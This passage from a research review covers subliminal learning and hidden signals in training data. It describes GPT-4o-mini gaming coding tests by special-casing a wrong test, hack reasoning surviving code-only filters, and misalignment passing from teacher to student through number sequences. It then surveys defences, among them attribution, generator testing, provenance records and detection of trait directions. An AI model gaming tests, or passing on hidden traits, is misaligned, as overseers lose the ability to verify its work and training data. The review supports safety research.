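In 2025, some of the researchers behind recontextualization tested the assumption with coding rows that contained no hacked answers. Each exercise had several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong one as a special case. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten responses per exercise, picked honest ones where they could, and deleted the remaining hacks. A language model checked for hacks, then one of the researchers read many of the rows and removed two or three hacks it had missed. The final set had only 146 rows.

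The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model with the hack-encouraging prompt still in place and another with it removed. On new exercises of the same kind, the first copy hacked less than before, while the second hacked significantly more, even though every answer it was fine-tuned on was honest.

This reverses recontextualization. The model wrote its responses under a prompt that encouraged cheating and was then trained on them under a neutral prompt, so it learned to behave the same way without the encouragement.

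The encouragement had affected the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. In one row, the model plans to return the first of three numbers to satisfy a faulty test, then writes code that correctly returns the largest. In the equivalent row for `Extract`, the model would consider returning `[1, 3]` before writing the correct function. A filter that checks only the code keeps such rows, so a model trained on them learns to consider the hack and might later carry it out.

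The simple model of inoculation described earlier wrongly predicts that hacking will fall in this case, because it counts only hacked answers and the data contains none. Its prediction would be better if it also counted reasoning about hacks, which the rows probably contained more often than GPT-4o-mini's ordinary responses. The results for other models fit this explanation. After training on the same rows without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. Even so, every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

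The researchers also reported that training on honest rows without the prompt that asked for hacks produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. This is less alarming than it sounds because the ordinary training kept that prompt, which works as an inoculation. Training on hacked rows without the prompt produced the most hacking.

The effect carried over to other models, so readable reasoning probably accounts for much of it. But it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the rows, so they may also have contained a hidden signal that only that model could pick up. Training on the code alone would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers reported no such run. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why frontier models hack today.

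### A preference learned from numbers

Hidden signals of this kind do exist. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that have no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* later published. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Use a system prompt to tell a model that it loves cats and thinks about them constantly. This model is the teacher.
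2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every response that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 that pass.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these rows, without the cat prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original work by Cloud and colleagues, students trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher named owls as their favourite 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. In another experiment, a teacher fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after they had removed numbers with negative associations.

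### Why imitation can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. The student then takes one small training step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be unrelated to the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, with learning rate $\eta$, its step is

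$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^{\top}\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore points partly in the direction of the teacher's change whenever that change affects the outputs, and it never points against it. If the teacher learned the trait by gradient descent, moving in that direction strengthens the trait in the student too.

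For example, an imaginary model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. It outputs the number $a+b$, and $b$ is also the strength of its preference for cats. Training the teacher to prefer cats more raises $b$, and therefore its output, by 0.1. A student with the teacher's original weights is then trained only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights by 0.05, so the student gains half of the teacher's extra preference for cats. The theorem requires a shared starting point because a different model that outputs $a-b$ would match the same rise by *lowering* $b$, which would weaken its preference for cats.

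The proof covers only the start of training, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains on random noise, copying only the teacher's three extra outputs.

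Although the student never trained on digits, it classified them with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. This slight alignment, repeated over many steps, was enough to teach the skill. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, the student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%.

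### The steering-vector explanation

The theorem doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, because the system prompt gives the teacher its preference without changing any weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that does. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour in some direction. They compute one for the cat prompt by averaging the difference it makes to the activations $h$ over many number prompts $x$:

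$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(\text{cat prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\bigr]$$

Adding this vector makes the model favour cats and also changes which digits it picks, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the digits. The student can reproduce the pattern in the digits by learning the same vector, which also makes it favour cats.

The evidence for this is fairly strong. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they replaced the cat prompt with the vector, the preference did pass. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference, so a single direction explains most of the effect.

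The theory also helps predict which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a stronger preference for an animal when its vector alone was better at making the model favour it (rank correlation 0.75). Students learned no preference for the four animals whose vectors had no effect, which included frogs and giraffes.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, because it was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small model. Calling subliminal learning an artefact is therefore too strong, although large models may still be less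 susceptible when fully fine-tuned.

The effect also depends on the prompt, much as conditional misalignment does. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student trained under its default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

### Faithful paraphrases

Few developers train chatbots on random numbers, but many use models to rewrite text, including for repair and text reframing. Gisler and colleagues tested whether rewriting can pass on a preference without changing the text's meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. For two of the animals, they also used sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies.

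A language model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded anything that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. For the unrelated sentences, they also removed any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal. A second judge disagreed with the first on only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared them with copies trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the animal prompt.

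| Teacher's favourite animal | Rise in preference, unrelated sentences (points) | Rise in preference, insulting sentences (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The insults made almost no difference. Merely mentioning the animals can't explain this, because students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults liked dolphins and eagles about as much as the original model did.

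The result is strong for dolphins and eagles but weak for the other three animals. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so a subtle shift in meaning might have got past both judges. But a real pipeline would probably have a looser filter, so a developer can't rely on a faithfulness check to keep a rewriter's preferences out of the data.

### Students built on a different model

If the signal depends on the inner workings of one model, the simplest defence is to generate the data with a different model. This works fairly well for data made of numbers, though researchers no longer think the model generating the data and the model trained on it must share a starting point for a trait to pass between them.

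Tang and colleagues used small models whose training history is public and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
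| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually small, with exceptions such as a 61-point rise in one pair with different starting weights and data order. The strongest results often came after very long training that also damaged the student's general use of language, so they may overstate the risk in practice.

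Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was instructed to love cats and then wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. The same paper cites work in which ordinary prose passed a preference between model families. However, Gisler and colleagues note that the prose in an earlier version of that work still contained associations with the trait. A better filter might have caught those associations.

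Using different models for the teacher and student gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's whole probability distribution instead of text the teacher wrote. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with this form of distillation, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text contained no bears, but the student still received the teacher's probabilities for animal words. In a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out those words almost eliminated transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. A developer who reads only the text would miss this signal, although it isn't hidden in the same sense as a preference passed on through numbers.

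Switching generators also has a drawback, because it makes every row off-policy for the student. It isn't an option for methods that train a model on its own output, such as repeated rounds of best-of-n. In those methods, the danger comes from any difference between the copy that writes the data and the copy that learns from it, such as a special system prompt or an extra round of fine-tuning.

### Favourite animals and dangerous traits

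Nearly all the evidence on how subliminal learning works, and on how to stop it, concerns favourite animals. These preferences are easy to detect from a one-word answer, but they are harmless, and dangerous traits may behave differently. A preference that fits a single steering vector passes easily, but a plan to deceive users only under certain conditions might not.

A few results involve traits other than animal preferences. The most relevant to safety is the misalignment that Cloud and colleagues passed through numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model fine-tuned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and another copy of the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, so useful skills can pass this way too. Training on honest code also increased hacking, which is relevant to safety, but readable reasoning explains at least part of the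 increase.

The amount of data needed is another reason for caution in judging the practical risk. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of rows, all from the same biased teacher in the standard experiments. Distillation from probabilities needs less variety. Tang and colleagues used it to get about 90% of the full effect by reusing a few hundred texts.

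### Looking for the responsible rows

When rows had visible faults, data attribution rarely did better than a judge that read them. A judge can't detect a trait by reading a list of numbers, so attribution should help most with subliminal learning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient-based methods on number sequences, using three models and three animals for each.

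The results depended heavily on the animal and the model. EK-FAC worked well for a Qwen student and a preference for dogs, where training on the top-ranked tenth of tokens produced as strong a preference as training on the full dataset. Deleting the highest-ranked rows brought the preference below its original level. EK-FAC was much less effective for elephants on the same model. On Olmo 3, ranking whole rows had almost no effect except for dogs. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

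Masking individual tokens generally worked better than deleting rows, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many rows. The best way to find these tokens was to compare teachers with different favourite animals and mark the positions where they would produce different numbers. But this requires access to such teachers and a good guess about the trait. EK-FAC also needs examples of the behaviour to trace, so neither method helps when nobody suspects the trait.

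Scrambling the data doesn't reliably remove the trait either. Earlier studies found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such small changes destroy the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each one, and these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

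### Testing the generator and recording its prompt

Since the rows may look innocent, Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generated them. For example, a generator's preference for an animal is obvious when someone asks it about animals, even if nobody can see that preference in the numbers it wrote. This is probably the most useful check for known risks, such as misalignment or reward hacking, because a developer can run the same tests on the generator as on the finished model. The tests have to use the same system prompt the generator had when it wrote the data.

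A teacher's score on a test for a trait still doesn't show how much of that trait its students will learn. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on documents with statements about how much people love bears. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students learned much less of it. A teacher that shows a trait only weakly is therefore not always safe to use.

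Provenance records, which Gisler and colleagues also recommend, make the tests more useful. For each row, the developer should record the model that wrote it, that model's base model, and the prompt it was given. If the generator later turns out to have a bad trait, the developer can remove everything it wrote without having to recognise the trait in any row. The prompt belongs in the record because the honest coding rows were risky only in combination with the prompt that had produced them, and a label such as "GPT-4o-mini, hacks removed" would have omitted it.

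Inoculation suits this situation because the developer can put the generator's original prompt back for training. In the coding experiment, hacking fell when the prompt stayed in place, which supports this approach. As with any inoculation, the trait may still return under that prompt or similar ones. If the trait came from the generator's own training, there is no prompt to restore, so the developer has to describe the trait, which requires knowing about it.

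Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to do without that knowledge. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the student on each. The tasks should change the weights in different ways, while the teacher's trait should push them the same way every time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ the covariance of the changes across tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

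$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks directions in which the tasks disagree and keeps those in which they agree. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, removing this direction from a student's weight changes suppressed its animal preference with little effect on the task it had learned. Pushing the weights far along the same direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal a trait nobody had thought to test for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports another method that identified nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone.

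Egan and colleagues' method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to work out what the direction does before removing it. A harmless habit that the teacher shows in every task could look the same as a dangerous one. The experiments used the same system prompt for every task, which made the preference unusually consistent. A backdoor that affects only some tasks would be harder to find this way.
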